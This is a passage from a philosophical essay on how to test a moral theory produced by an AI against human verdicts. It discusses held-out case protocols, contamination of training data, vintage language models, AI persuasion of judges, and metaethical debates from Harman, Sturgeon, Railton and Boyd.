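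Rawls would exclude those 20 people's verdicts. To do this, testers would have to ask judges how they reached their answers, and people don't always know. A theory from an AI has an advantage, since judges can't deliberately apply principles that nobody has thought of yet. But the advantage disappears if the new principles mostly agree with utilitarianism, because the same 20 judges would raise the new theory's score too. Testers should therefore report the results with and without the judges who follow a theory.

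Rawls was looking for principles implicit in people's verdicts, so he did not want to exclude judges who follow a principle without realizing it. He thought a principle gained support if competent judges seemed to apply it intuitively. If a theory describes a pattern that judges follow but have never stated, we have learned something about the judges. This doesn't settle whether we have also learned something about right and wrong, but the result of the test was not fixed in advance.

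### Judges chosen for agreeing

Testers could get a good score for almost any theory by finding fault with the judges who disagree with it. Rawls's definition of a competent judge prevents this because it doesn't mention anyone's verdicts. But his criteria are not morally neutral. He wanted a judge to give every interest the care she would give it if it were her own, and someone who believes that people owe much more to their families than to strangers might not accept that as a mark of competence.

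*What Is Reflective Equilibrium?* (2007), a handout for a Harvard philosophy course, raises a similar doubt about two of the usual filters. Excluding verdicts from people who stand to gain seems unfair to ethical egoism, the view that each person should do what serves her own interests. Excluding verdicts from people who are upset could discard good evidence, because people might recognize a terrible wrong better when they are outraged than when they are calm.

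Testers can't define a good judge without some assumptions of this kind, but they can publish their criteria before they collect any verdicts and report how the results change when they relax each one. If a theory matches 80 per cent of calm judges' verdicts but only 50 per cent of angry judges' verdicts, readers who trust angry judges can rely on the second figure.

### Verdicts revised to fit

Reflective equilibrium allows people to change a verdict because it conflicts with an attractive principle. Rawls went further in 1971. *Rawls' Concept of Reflective Equilibrium* (2010) explains that he wanted to leave open the possibility that reading about a theory of justice would transform the reader's sense of justice. A utilitarian might have different verdicts after reading his book.

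Revising verdicts to fit a theory can improve the theory's record. In the small example from Beisbart and colleagues' model, principle B at first matched three of the four verdicts it covered. It later matched all four, but only because the person had reversed the fourth verdict to agree with it.

To prevent this, testers can record each judge's verdicts before she sees the theory and score the theory against those. They should keep her later verdicts too, because people sometimes revise a verdict for a good reason. Rawls hoped that when a principle overturned a verdict, someone would find an independent explanation of the mistake, such as a false belief about the facts or a narrow bias. Testers could check such an explanation by giving it to new judges without mentioning the theory. If these judges change their verdicts, the explanation persuades people who have no theory to protect. If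 only people who have read the theory change their verdicts, the theory itself probably persuaded them.

### Answers in the training text

Large language models are trained on philosophers' verdicts about many cases, so those cases and close copies of them are not novel. Developers can write new cases after a model's training ends. Older models gave reworded scenarios nearly the same ratings as the originals, so developers can make some of the new cases resemble famous ones but differ in a detail that ought to change the answer.

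Memorized answers are a bigger problem for an opaque predictor than for a stated theory. A network with billions of parameters can store answers to far more cases than a theory that fits on one page. If a short theory gives the right verdicts on 60 varied cases, it must have captured something general.

However, this is true only if the theory has definite implications. Suppose it forbids "unreasonable harm". If the AI decides which harms are unreasonable, it can draw on everything it has read. Human helpers would draw on their own moral views, which could be just as circular. Testers could ask two teams with different moral views what the theory implies about each case. If the teams disagree about a case, the theory is too vague to predict anything about it.

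The AI will also have learned from its training text how people generally think about harm, promises and fairness. This is no more circular than Mendeleev learning chemistry from the elements he already knew. Every theory is built from some material, and the test is whether it still works on cases that weren't used to build it.

### Models that have read only old text

Developers could keep the answers out of a model more reliably by training it only on text written before those answers existed. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a model with 13 billion parameters trained on English text from before 1931. If no later text was included by mistake, its training data contains no discussion of trolley problems. Developers could ask such a model for a moral theory and test the theory on verdicts that people reached after the model's cutoff. Some models have more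 recent cutoffs. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), a paper on models trained on old Polish text, mentions a separate family with one model for each year from 1999 to 2024.

Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) argue in *Time Machine Experiments* that telling a current model to answer as if it were 1930 is not a reliable substitute for a model trained only on earlier text, because the current model still contains later information. But later text also gets into models meant to exclude it. Talkie contains information about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) found in *A Language Model from 1913* that their own model contained information about the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. They traced the leak to journals and other serials that began before 1913. The catalogue sometimes dated every volume by the year the series started,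 so later volumes got into the training data.

Luo and colleagues tested for leakage by asking their model about historical events. The leakiest version's answers showed some knowledge of only 0.6 per cent of 1,168 events from after the cutoff. But they showed knowledge of only 20 per cent of 576 earlier events, so most of what leaked in may not have shown up in the answers. Luo and colleagues also warn that social values from after 1913 could have leaked in and are hard to detect. A more modern attitude to race, unlike the Civil Rights Act, has no date attached. Leaked values are a greater danger to a test of a moral theory than leaked facts about events.

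Developers can also introduce modern attitudes when they teach a model to hold a conversation. Levine and colleagues had one current AI model grade talkie's replies and another chat with it, and they acknowledge that the grading inevitably made talkie's behaviour less true to its period. Luo and colleagues were stricter, requiring almost every word of the model's reply in each training example to come from a passage written before 1913.

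Yakura and colleagues used talkie to study beliefs about the past, not to test a moral theory. They asked 240 people in the United States and Britain to predict the moral verdicts of either talkie or GPT-5.5, a current model. Beforehand, participants tended to think that people a hundred years ago cared more about being good than people do today. Those who predicted talkie's verdicts lowered their average rating of people a century ago from 5.5 to 4.7 on a seven-point scale, while the other group's rating barely changed.

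To prepare, the researchers chose twelve contested questions on matters such as contraception, capital punishment and interracial marriage, and the two models gave opposing answers to ten. They also compared talkie with the earliest available polls. Its answers matched the majority's on five of eight questions from old Gallup surveys, hardly better than chance. The polls date from 1936 or later, so they are an imperfect check on a model of 1930. Yakura and colleagues add that a model like talkie extrapolates from what people wrote and libraries preserved, which may differ from what most people believed.

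Talkie would therefore be a poor predictor of today's verdicts, but a theory drawn from the same old text could do better. Participants noticed that talkie's answers supported equality in general but judged particular groups unequally. A theory that kept the general principle and dropped the exceptions would predict many verdicts that became common only decades later. This would be impressive if the model had selected the principle without help, but the researchers know what happened after 1930 and could pick the principle that later became widely accepted. To rule this out, they would need to decide how to choose between candidate theories before seeing how any of them performs.

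These models are also still weak. Luo and colleagues' model scored 28 per cent on a hard set of multiple-choice school science questions, and talkie scored 36 per cent. Guessing would score about 25 per cent. Neither model is likely to produce a moral theory worth testing. Levine and colleagues estimated in April 2026 that they could collect enough old text to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT.

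Talkie already has a "modern twin" with the same design but trained on text from the web. When vintage models are good enough, developers could ask a vintage model and its modern twin for a theory each and test both theories on the same present-day verdicts. If the modern twin's theory did much better, text written since 1930 probably contributed a lot to its success. Part of the difference could also come from poor machine transcription of the old books, which slowed talkie's learning.

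### Judges persuaded by the AI

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) describes an experiment in which 53 people rated moral scenarios. They then discussed four of the scenarios with a chatbot instructed to change their judgements and another four with a control chatbot. The persuasive chatbot made some judgements stricter and others more lenient, while the control chatbot had no effect.

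The shifts were large, between 0.7 and 1.6 standard deviations, and two weeks later they had grown to between 1.0 and 2.1. If they had soon faded, they might only have been politeness, as *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) points out. The participants did not realize that one chatbot was trying to persuade them, and they found both chatbots equally convincing. So testers can't rely on judges to report that an AI has influenced them, or expect the influence to wear off within two weeks.

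In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026), younger and older adults judged the bystander's switch and the footbridge case, then received counterarguments from a language model. About 32 per cent reversed their verdict on the switch and 37 per cent on the footbridge. Nobody received the same kind of argument from a person, so the study doesn't show that AI is especially persuasive. But arguments this effective could change the result of a test, whoever wrote them. Suppose an AI's theory forbids an act that 60 of 100 judges permit. If the AI argues for the theory and a third of those 60 change their minds, 60 judges will then forbid the act, and the theory's prediction will succeed where it would have failed.

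We could welcome this if the arguments that persuaded people were the good ones, but the evidence from politics is discouraging. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 language models on 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 participants, and found that the methods that made the models more persuasive also made their statements less accurate. If a chatbot can make people stricter or more lenient on request, its success in persuading them is weak evidence that it is right.

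Judges should therefore give their verdicts before they read anything the AI has written about its theory. This is easy to arrange for a single test, but some judges may have discussed moral questions with the same AI for years and picked up parts of its outlook before anyone wrote the theory down. Testers could compare these judges with people who rarely use AI, or run the test before releasing the model. If nearly everyone eventually gets moral advice from a few AI models, testers will struggle to find judges AI has not influenced, and may have to rely on verdicts recorded earlier.

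### Counting the same verdict twice

Circularity can also enter through the arguments for a theory. Norman Daniels, an American philosopher, thought that philosophers who considered only verdicts and the principles that fit them had made moral theories too hard to justify. In *Wide reflective equilibrium and theory acceptance in ethics*, he added background theories, such as theories of what a person is or what role morality plays in society. A principle gains support if it fits the best background theories as well as the verdicts.

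Suppose someone accepts a rule against killing one patient to save five with his organs. She defends the rule with a background theory that persons are separate, so a benefit to one can't make up for a loss to another. If her only reason to believe the theory is her verdict that a surgeon may not kill the one patient, she has counted that verdict twice. The theory gives the rule extra support if she can base the theory on something else, such as her verdict that a court may not punish one brother for the other's theft.

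Daniels therefore required at least a significant part of the verdicts that support the background theories to be different from the verdicts that support the principles. He thought meeting this requirement would show that the principles are more than "accidental generalizations". A principle could fit a set of verdicts by accident, just as everyone at a dinner could happen to be left-handed, which gives us no reason to expect the next guest to be left-handed too.

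Zahar's idea of use-novelty, that a fact can count as a prediction if the theorist did not use it to build the theory, is similar to Daniels's requirement in that both rule out using the same evidence for two purposes. But a novel prediction puts a theory at risk of refutation in a way that Daniels's requirement doesn't. A verdict on a new transplant case could refute the rule about organs, but a verdict about punishing the brothers could not, because the rule implies nothing about punishing them.

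D. W. Haslett objected that Daniels's requirement encourages people to hold back some verdicts just so they can introduce them later and claim independent support. Knight, in *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium*, replies that the requirement only forbids using a verdict twice and does not require anyone to save verdicts for later. In a held-out test, testers do hold verdicts back on purpose, but they do so to give the theory a chance to fail. Afterwards, the developers can use those verdicts along with the rest to improve the theory, provided they find new cases for the next test.

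The Harvard handout raises a more basic difficulty. In reflective equilibrium, the principles are supposed to account for all of a person's considered verdicts, so it is unclear which verdicts supported the principles and which supported the background theories. Someone who has thought about ethics for years could hardly reconstruct which verdicts played which role. A machine's developers can do this more easily because they can keep a list of the verdicts they gave it, though the list won't include what it learned from the rest of its training text.

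### Checking moral judgement with moral judgement

Even if testers avoided all these problems, they would still be comparing a moral theory with people's moral judgements, which they could check only against other moral judgements. If people are badly wrong about morality in general, a theory that predicts their judgements is also wrong, and the test will not reveal this.

The American philosopher William Alston described a similar problem with the senses. To show that her eyesight is reliable, a person might list many occasions when she seemed to see a cup and there was one. But she knows about the cups only because she looked, touched them or asked someone who had. Alston called this kind of argument epistemically circular. Its conclusion isn't among its premises, but she can't know that the premises are true without relying on the senses she is trying to defend. A fortune-teller could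 defend a crystal ball in the same way, by using the ball to check its own past answers.

People cannot check all their senses at once from outside, but Alston thought it reasonable to keep trusting them, as with any well-established practice, unless there is some reason to think them unreliable. He also argued that the senses support themselves in ways that could have failed, since by relying on them people can predict what they will see next and find out how eyes and ears work. A circular check can therefore be informative if it could have failed. In the same way, a held-out test is informative about whether a set of principles captures people's verdicts, because the principles could fail to match them.

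Agreement between the senses gives perception a further advantage. Agreement is strong evidence only when the sources don't share their mistakes, and sight and touch are unlikely to go wrong in the same way at the same time, because sight depends on light and touch on pressure. Suppose each gives the wrong answer to one yes-or-no question in ten. If their errors are independent, they will agree 82 per cent of the time, and when they agree they will be right about 99 per cent of the time. If they always make the same errors, they will agree every time but still be right only 90 per cent of the time.

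It is hard to find two sources of moral judgement as independent as sight and touch. Neighbours learn much of their morality from the same people, so they can share the same mistakes, as Kant's neighbours would have shared his mistaken views about marriage. People from distant societies or centuries are more independent, so their agreement on a contested question would be stronger evidence, but it is also rarer. Within one person, an intuition about a principle can support an intuition about a case, as when someone finds it plausible both that courts may never punish the innocent and that a judge may not convict an innocent man to stop a riot. But the same upbringing could have produced both intuitions.

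Mistakes in perception also tend to have consequences that people notice whatever they believe. Someone who misjudges a step falls, but a man who wrongly thought himself superior to his wife could live comfortably with his error. His wife might have been miserable, but her misery would count as evidence against his view only for someone who already thought it mattered.

Rawls's comparison with inductive logic, the study of how evidence supports conclusions, is a limited reply to the charge of circularity. Philosophers test general rules about evidence against their judgements of particular pieces of evidence and, as in ethics, have no separate way of checking those judgements. If that were enough to discredit ethics, it would discredit science too. But people who reason well about evidence can point to eclipses they predicted and bridges that stayed up. Ethics has no comparable record that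 both sides of a moral dispute would accept, so the circularity is more worrying there.

### A worked protocol

A test that takes these complaints seriously could go as follows.

1. The developers write down the AI's theory, including definitions of its main terms, and can no longer change it. They also publish their criteria for choosing judges.
2. Philosophers write new cases on which the theory and its strongest known rival should give opposite verdicts. Critics of the theory write half the cases and critics of the rival write the other half, so that neither side can fill the test with cases that suit it. They describe the facts without words such as "cruel" or "unfair".
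3. Two teams who have not seen any verdicts on these cases work out what each theory implies. The testers keep the first 30 cases from each group of critics on which the teams agree, and report how many they had to discard because a theory was too vague.
4. An opaque predictor, trained on the same verdicts as the AI's theory, also gives its answers. Someone outside the project seals all the predictions.
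5. Judges who have not seen the theory or discussed the cases with an AI read related cases together before giving their verdicts. They judge the cases again a week later, and say whether they applied a principle deliberately.
6. The outsider opens the predictions and compares them with the majority's first verdicts.
7. The judges then read the theory, with arguments for and against it. The testers record any changes of mind but do not count them as successful predictions.

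Powers doubted that ethics has enough good cases to hold some back for testing, but in this test the critics write new ones. The numbers below are invented.

| Source of the answers | Majority verdicts matched, out of 60 |
|---|---|
| The AI's theory | 42 |
| The rival theory | 18 |
| The opaque predictor | 50 |
| The same judges a week later | 55 |

The two theories disagree about every case, so their scores add up to 60. If the cases were independent and equally likely to favour either theory, the AI's theory would do this well about once in 750 tests. The AI's theory has clearly beaten this rival. But the opaque predictor matched eight more verdicts, so the theory has missed a pattern in the verdicts. The judges changed the majority verdict on five cases, so we shouldn't expect any theory to match all 60.

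The critics chose cases on which two good theories disagree, and both theories would do much better on ordinary questions. The theory's score of 42 out of 60 therefore does not mean that it is right about 70 per cent of moral questions. The test also cannot distinguish the theory from another that is deontically equivalent to it.

The protocol answers some of the complaints better than others.

| Complaint | How the protocol responds | What it leaves open |
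|---|---|---|
| The judges already held the theory | They have not seen it, and they report any principle they applied | People don't always know how they reached a verdict |
| The testers chose judges who agreed | The criteria are public before any verdicts come in | The criteria contain some moral assumptions |
| The judges revised their verdicts to fit | Only verdicts from before they saw the theory count | Nothing |
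| The AI had read the answers | The cases are new, and people apply the theory | The new cases may resemble old ones |
| The AI persuaded the judges | They read its arguments only afterwards | They may have used the AI for years |
| Only moral judgement checks moral judgement | It doesn't | All of it |

More resources would help with several of the gaps, since testers could recruit judges from many countries, including people who rarely use AI, and commission stranger cases. This would not answer the last complaint in the table, because every new judge would still be making moral judgements. A successful test supports a theory as true, and not just as a good description of how people judge, only if there is some reason to think that people's considered verdicts are usually right.

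## Does predicting a verdict show that it is right?

An anthropologist can learn to predict which foods a community will call unclean without thinking that any food is unclean. A moral theory that predicts people's verdicts may likewise be a good theory only of how people judge. Whether it could also be a good theory of right and wrong depends on how verdicts relate to moral truth, if there is any.

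### A grammar of moral judgement

Linguists hardly have this problem. English speakers say "a big red balloon" and not "a red big balloon", although few of them could state a rule about it. A linguist who thinks that words for size come before words for colour can test the idea on phrases nobody has used, such as "a tiny purple submarine" and "a purple tiny submarine". If speakers accept the first and reject the second, that confirms the linguist's hypothesis about English, and it would be odd to ask whether the speakers are also right about the word order.

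Rawls compared moral theory with this kind of work in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). People can judge indefinitely many new cases, and a moral theory could begin as an attempt to describe that ability. John Mikhail, an American legal scholar, turned the comparison into a research programme. He proposes that people have an unconscious moral grammar, which sorts an act into ends, means and side effects before they judge it. On his account, people's verdicts about trolley cases follow a ban on intentional battery and a version of the doctrine of double effect, though few people can state either principle.

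Hauser, Young and Cushman (2008), in *Reviving Rawls's Linguistic Analogy*, also suggest that unconscious principles underlie moral judgement. They used a very large web survey and data on patients with brain damage to compare four models of how people judge. They concluded that at least some moral judgements are universal and come from principles that people can't access and could not have learned from explicit teaching. If so, asking judges which principles they applied, as the worked protocol does, will miss some of the most important ones.

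Linguists distinguish competence, which is what a speaker knows of her language, from performance, which is how she uses it on a given occasion. "The rat the cat the dog chased bit died" obeys the rules of English, but most people reject it because they lose track of who did what. A linguist can attribute that rejection to performance and keep the rules. A moral theorist can similarly disregard the verdict of a judge who was tired or misread the case. She is trying to describe the judge's competence, and correct predictions on new cases are good evidence that she has done so accurately.

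The American philosopher Thomas Nagel objected in 1973 that whatever native speakers agree on is English, but an act isn't necessarily wrong because ordinary people agree in condemning it. The distinction between competence and performance doesn't remove this difficulty. When Kant's neighbours approved of marriages in which the wife was subordinate, their approval was part of their moral competence, not a performance error like losing track of a long sentence. An accurate grammar of their judgements would have to include it. Mikhail can accept this, because he separates whether a principle describes people's judgements from whether they ought to accept it. A held-out test is a very good way to answer the first question. To use its result to answer the second, we need a reason to think that people's competence is competence *at morality*, as good eyesight is competence at seeing what is there.

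### Harman's proton

Gilbert Harman, another American philosopher, gave the best-known argument that no such reason is available in *Ethics and observation* (1977). He begins with the principle that one should always choose five people alive and one dead over five dead and one alive. The organ case seems to refute this principle, but Harman points out that we have only compared it with our feelings about an imagined example. Physicists also do thought experiments, but they can then test their theories with real experiments.

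People also seem to make moral observations out in the world. Someone who comes round a corner and finds children setting fire to a cat sees that this is wrong without having to work it out. Harman accepts this as an observation even though it depends on her moral outlook, because every observation depends on some background theory. She couldn't even see that a cat was burning without knowing something about cats and fire. His challenge is about what explains her observation.

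He compares her with a physicist who sees a vapour trail in a cloud chamber and thinks, "There goes a proton." The physicist's thought is evidence for his theory because the theory explains the proton, the proton explains the trail, and the trail explains the thought. The thought would not be evidence that a proton had gone by if his training alone explained it just as well.

To explain why the woman thought "That's wrong", we need to mention the children, the burning cat and the moral sensibility she grew up with. Adding that the act really was wrong doesn't seem to explain anything more, so her thought is evidence about her but apparently not about morality.

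Harman notes that "observation" can mean either what the judge observed, namely that burning the cat is wrong, or the event of her thinking so. A principle against causing needless suffering explains why burning the cat is wrong, but it doesn't seem to explain why she thinks so. A held-out test collects observations in the second sense. The AI's theory may explain why an act is wrong, but the judge's psychology seems to be enough to explain why she marked it wrong.

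Nobody can see or touch a number, but Harman thinks observation gives mathematics some indirect support, because scientists need mathematics to explain the observations that support physics. He could find no observation whose explanation needed a purely moral assumption in the same way.

### Sturgeon's reply

Nicholas Sturgeon answered that moral facts often do help explain what people think and do. MIT OpenCourseWare's *24.231 Ethics* (2009) sets out the test he used. If an assumption is irrelevant to explaining some fact, the fact would have held even if the assumption had been false.

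Suppose, then, that the children had not been doing anything wrong. An act can't switch from wrong to right while everything else about it stays the same, so we have to imagine them doing something different. Cline (2015), in *Moral Explanations, Thick and Thin*, suggests pouring water on the cat to clean its fur. The woman would not have condemned that. Her judgement therefore depended on whether the act was wrong, and the wrongness passes the test. Sturgeon similarly argues that if slavery had been less bad, it would have involved less suffering, and the movement against it in the United States would probably have grown more slowly.

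Some people would condemn an act even if it were not wrong. An observer who hates children, and assumes they are misbehaving whenever they enjoy themselves, would have condemned them for washing the cat as well as for burning it. The wrongness of burning it therefore plays no part in explaining his verdict. So on Sturgeon's view, it is usually an empirical question whether a person's verdicts depend on the moral facts.

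Harman may have had a different comparison in mind, in which the burning, the cat's pain and the children's motives are all the same but none of this was wrong. The woman would still have condemned it. Sturgeon grants this, but says the same is true of the physicist. If the physicist's background theory were wildly mistaken and protons had nothing to do with vapour trails, he would still have looked at the trail and thought "proton". As Cline explains the reply, Harman's contrast is convincing only if we assume that the physicist's theory is roughly true and the woman's moral views are roughly false.

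I think Sturgeon's reply succeeds as a defence but is of little use for testing one moral theory against another, because it assumes that our moral beliefs are roughly right.

To decide whether Thomson would still have permitted turning the trolley in the loop case if turning it had been wrong, we first have to imagine what would make it wrong. A defender of the rule against using people thinks it is already wrong, and concludes that Thomson permitted it anyway. A defender of the new-threat rule imagines that turning the trolley also sets off a rockslide, and expects that Thomson would then have forbidden it. Each side uses its own theory to decide whether her judgement is sensitive to the moral facts.

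Another worry is that the ordinary facts are enough to explain the woman's reaction. The cat's pain accounts for it, and the wrongness seems to add nothing to the explanation. Sturgeon answers that the same reasoning would get rid of beliefs, desires and DNA, since someone could say that the particles they consist of explain everything. Biologists still use DNA to explain things.

### Predicting unrest instead of verdicts

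Harman himself allowed that there could be evidence about morality. The average American never causes anything, yet we can have evidence about the average American, because facts about the average are built out of facts about actual Americans. If moral facts were similarly built out of ordinary facts, evidence about those ordinary facts would be evidence about morality, and a moral theory could predict things other than verdicts. Naturalists, who hold that moral facts are part of the natural world, have tried to identify the ordinary facts involved.

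Railton's *Moral Realism* (1986) contains the most detailed proposal. He takes the right arrangement to be the one that people would rationally approve of if they counted everyone's interests equally and had full and vivid information. A society that heavily discounts some group's interests departs from this standard, and Railton expects it to have a potential for unrest, just as a person who neglects some of her own interests is liable to end up dissatisfied.

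The potential for unrest may stay hidden for a long time. Members of the group may have grown up wanting no more than they get, or they may be scattered, weak or afraid of repression. New World plantation slavery lasted for hundreds of years. But Railton expects unrest to break out when repression weakens, or when the group gains resources or stops believing that change is impossible, and he expects it to push the society towards giving the group's interests more weight.

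Other philosophers have offered similar explanations, for instance that racial oppression caused political instability in South Africa under apartheid. Critics reply that people's *belief* that they were oppressed explains the protests well enough. Railton has a good answer, which uses the example of a society that all its members believe to be just, although it discounts the interests of some of them. He predicts that alienation and low morale will appear, and authority will become less effective, before anyone changes their mind about whether the society is just. Since nobody yet believes that the society is unjust, that belief can't explain these symptoms, but the discounting of interests can. It may also explain why people later come to believe that the society is unjust.

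Railton thinks three broad historical trends fit his account, though he calls his sketch of them simple-minded. Moral concern has spread from the tribe to larger and larger groups. Moral principles have come to depend more on effects on people and less on divine command or codes of honour. Norms against aggression, theft and promise-breaking, which benefit nearly everyone and which nearly everyone could break, became established more easily than norms against slavery, caste or the subordination of women.

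In *How to Be a Moral Realist*, Boyd (1988) holds that observation plays the same part in ethics as it does in science. He sketches a theory on which moral goodness consists in a cluster of human goods, such as friendship, health and control over one's own life, together with whatever makes them support one another, perhaps including democracy and mutual respect. Which arrangements do this is an empirical question, and the experiments are historical. Boyd argues that nobody could have understood what democracy contributes to people's lives before there were limited democracies to learn from, and that those experiments also made it easier to see how peculiar slavery was.

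### Is this an independent check?

Unlike a held-out test, this kind of check does not depend on verdicts. Suppose an AI's theory condemns a country's treatment of its domestic servants, while everyone there, servants included, calls it fair. The theory would fail a test against local verdicts. Researchers could instead look for the signs that Railton mentions, along with practical ones such as servants leaving whenever another job turns up. If they found these signs, they would have evidence that the arrangement is bad for the servants, and the verdicts may have rested on a false belief that the servants were content. A similar check might have revealed the error about wives that Kant shared with his neighbours.

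Unrest is a crude measure of injustice, though. Children and future generations can't organize a protest, as Railton notes, so any pressure on their behalf has to come from others who identify with them. He also observes that oppressed groups often rise up only when someone threatens a customary entitlement. Privileged groups also rise up when their entitlements are threatened, so someone who counted riots without asking whose interests were at stake could easily mistake the loss of a privilege for an injustice.

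The predictions also can't settle most disputes between moral theories. Railton concedes in a note that his evidence is too coarse to separate his theory from close rivals, such as one on which the distribution of benefits matters as well as their total, or one on which only pleasure is good. Verdicts on the loop case can't be tested this way either, because people won't riot over them.

A harder problem is that people can accept every prediction and still reject the moral theory. A dictator could use Railton's account to decide where to station his police. He would agree that ignoring the miners' interests causes strikes, and deny that this makes it wrong. Railton discusses a similar character, Hume's "sensible knave", who knows which institutions are just and doesn't care. But the dictator may care about morality and think that it favours the strong. A strike can't show that he is mistaken,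 because he rejects the claim that rightness depends on counting everyone's interests equally. Railton offers that claim as a plausible account of what people are doing when they make moral judgements, supported partly by what it explains, and doesn't claim to prove it.

Cline raises a related difficulty. The most convincing moral explanations use words like "oppression", "honesty" and "kindness", which describe as well as evaluate. Cline relies on the philosopher Pekka Väyrynen's view that the evaluation comes from what speakers assume in conversation, not from what the words mean. If that is right, "oppression caused the protests" is a descriptive explanation, and someone could accept it without agreeing that oppression is wrong. A naturalist could say "wrongness caused the protests" instead, but that explanation is much less convincing. Or she could identify wrongness with some descriptive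 property, as Harman eventually did, but then she has to defend that identification.

If Boyd's theory is right, some cases in a held-out test may have no correct verdict to predict. He thinks the major moral theories agree about nearly all actual cases because human goods usually support one another, so how a theory weighs them makes little difference. In many of the contrived cases that philosophers discuss, these goods conflict, and Boyd suspects there is often no right answer. If he is right, this may be true of some of the 60 disputed cases in the worked protocol.

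### What a success would support

How much a successful prediction shows about morality depends on what, if anything, makes a verdict right.

| View | What makes a verdict right | What a successful test supports |
|---|---|---|
| Constructivism and ideal-observer theories | people would reach it under ideal reflection | the theory's verdicts, if the judges' reflection came close to the ideal |
| Moral realism | facts that don't depend on what people conclude | the theory's verdicts, if judges tend to detect those facts |
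| Expressivism | nothing it describes, since it expresses an attitude | a forecast of which acts people will condemn |
| Error theory | nothing | a description of how people judge |

Constructivists and ideal-observer theorists have the most reason to treat a successful prediction as evidence that the verdict is right. On one familiar view of colour, a tomato is red if it looks red to normal people in daylight, so anyone who can predict how things look to them can predict which things are red. Similarly, if an act is wrong because people would condemn it after ideal reflection, then a theory that predicts what they would condemn also predicts what is wrong. But the judges in the test may not have been close to ideal. They had only a week, and perhaps some prejudices that fuller information would have removed. More careful judges would improve the test because their verdicts would be closer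 to the ones that, on these views, determine what is wrong.

If ideal reflection can lead to more than one conclusion, as it did in the formal model of reflective equilibrium, a constructivist has to say that some cases have no right verdict or that the right verdict depends on where reflection starts. An AI's theory could then be true for the people who served as judges and false for people who started from different views.

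An error theorist, whom Harman calls an extreme nihilist, would deny that the test can support any moral theory as true, even if every prediction is correct. She thinks that nothing is ever right or wrong, and that people who say otherwise are mistaken, as an atheist thinks believers are. The result could still interest her, because if the AI's principles match 95 per cent of new verdicts, they describe an illusion that governs much of human life. Harman finds her view hard to accept because it implies that slavery was not unjust, but he adds that people once found it hard to believe that the earth was round.

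Expressivists say that moral judgements express feelings or serve as commands rather than describe facts. *Moral Realism* (2014) objects that when people think about morality, they seem to be expressing beliefs that are true or false, and not true merely because somebody holds them. On a simple expressivist view, a developer who reads the results learns what the judges disapprove of, but to accept the theory she has to disapprove of those things herself, and a score can't make her do that. She may still have a practical reason to pay attention to the verdicts. If the judges resemble her and had more time to think, she can use their verdicts to predict how she will feel when she has thought longer, and she may prefer to act on the attitudes she expects to keep.

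### How strong is the evidence for a realist?

Realists hold that moral facts don't depend on what anyone concludes. For them, a verdict is like a reading from an instrument that is sometimes wrong, and we can calculate how much a set of readings should change their beliefs.

Suppose each verdict is right with probability *r*, and that a mistake on one case makes a mistake on another no more likely. Theories A and B give opposite verdicts on *n* cases, and the judges side with A on *k* of them. If A is right about all the cases, the judges were right *k* times and wrong *n* − *k* times, so the probability of their verdicts is *r*<sup>*k*</sup>(1 − *r*)<sup>*n*−*k*</sup>. If B is right about all of them, the judges were wrong *k* times and right the rest, which has probability (1 − *r*)<sup>*k*</sup>*r*<sup>*n*−*k*</sup>. Dividing one by the other tells us how strongly the verdicts favour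 A over B:

(*r*/(1 − *r*))<sup>2*k*−*n*</sup>

The exponent is A's lead, because every match for B cancels one for A. The table gives the factor for ten cases.

| Chance that a verdict is right | A matches 10 of 10 | A matches 7 of 10 | A matches 10 of 10, but all errors share one cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1/58 | 1/5 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 58 | 5 | 1.5 |
| 0.7 | 4,800 | 30 | 2.3 |

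If the judges' errors are independent, even mediocre judges provide strong evidence. If they are right only 60 per cent of the time, a perfect score favours A by about 58 to 1. If they do no better than chance, the score is not evidence either way. If they are usually wrong about this kind of case, every match is evidence against A.

The factor has to be weighed against how plausible the theories were before the test. If B seemed 100 times as likely as A, a factor of 58 in A's favour still leaves B slightly ahead. The factor also compares only these two theories, and both may be wrong. In the worked protocol, the AI's theory matched 42 of 60 verdicts, 24 more than its rival. With *r* at 0.6, this result favours the AI's theory by about 17,000 to 1. Someone with more faith in the judges, who puts *r* at 0.9, gets a far larger factor. But if *r* is 0.9, a theory that was right about every case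 would match 42 or fewer verdicts only about once in 70,000 tests, so she should conclude that neither theory is right about all of them.

The last column ought to worry a realist. If all the judges' errors have one cause, such as a shared upbringing, then either all ten verdicts are right or all ten are wrong. The tenth verdict adds nothing to the first, and the factor stays at 1.5 however many cases there are. Even if *r* were 0.9, the factor could not rise above 9. Real judges are somewhere between the two extremes, so the number of cases in a test can badly mislead us about how much evidence it provides.

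Finding judges whose errors have different causes helps more than adding cases. Suppose testers recruit groups from five unrelated moral traditions, each with its own single source of error and each right with probability 0.6. If all five groups side with A, the factor is 1.5<sup>5</sup>, or about 7.6. That is still modest, but it's about five times the most that one group could provide, however many cases it judged.

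The answer then depends on *r*, which nobody can measure without making moral assumptions. The value of *r* must also be the one for disputed cases, because people may be right about nearly every ordinary question and still do no better than chance on the cases where good theories disagree.

Naturalists can at least say why *r* might be above one half. Boyd argues that evolution and ordinary psychology explain why people can recognize many of their own and other people's needs, and that sympathy helps them do it. His argument requires people's background moral beliefs to have been roughly true for a long time. He thinks they can have been, even if most people wrongly believed that morality came from God, just as biologists before Darwin learned an enormous amount of anatomy while believing that God designed animals. This is a reasonable case for trusting people's verdicts about cruelty, but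 a much weaker one for trusting their verdicts about cases involving tractors and turntables.

Non-naturalists, who believe in moral facts that are not part of the natural world, have more to explain. *Do Normative Facts Need to Explain?* (2000) questions Harman's demand that moral facts must explain something if we are to believe in them. But even if a fact can exist without explaining anything we observe, it is hard to see how people came to be right about it more often than chance. Some realists are optimistic anyway. Swinburne, in *How to Define ‘Moral Realism’*, holds that people can start from the moral beliefs they happen to have and reach a system of true ones through reflective equilibrium.

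Agreement between unrelated traditions may not support realism, because both realists and error theorists can explain it. Realists can say that people who detect the same facts should tend to reach the same verdicts. But if Hauser and colleagues are right that some moral principles are universal and unconscious, people everywhere would agree on some cases because they have the same kind of mind. The five traditions would then share a source of error, and the factor would fall back towards 1.5.

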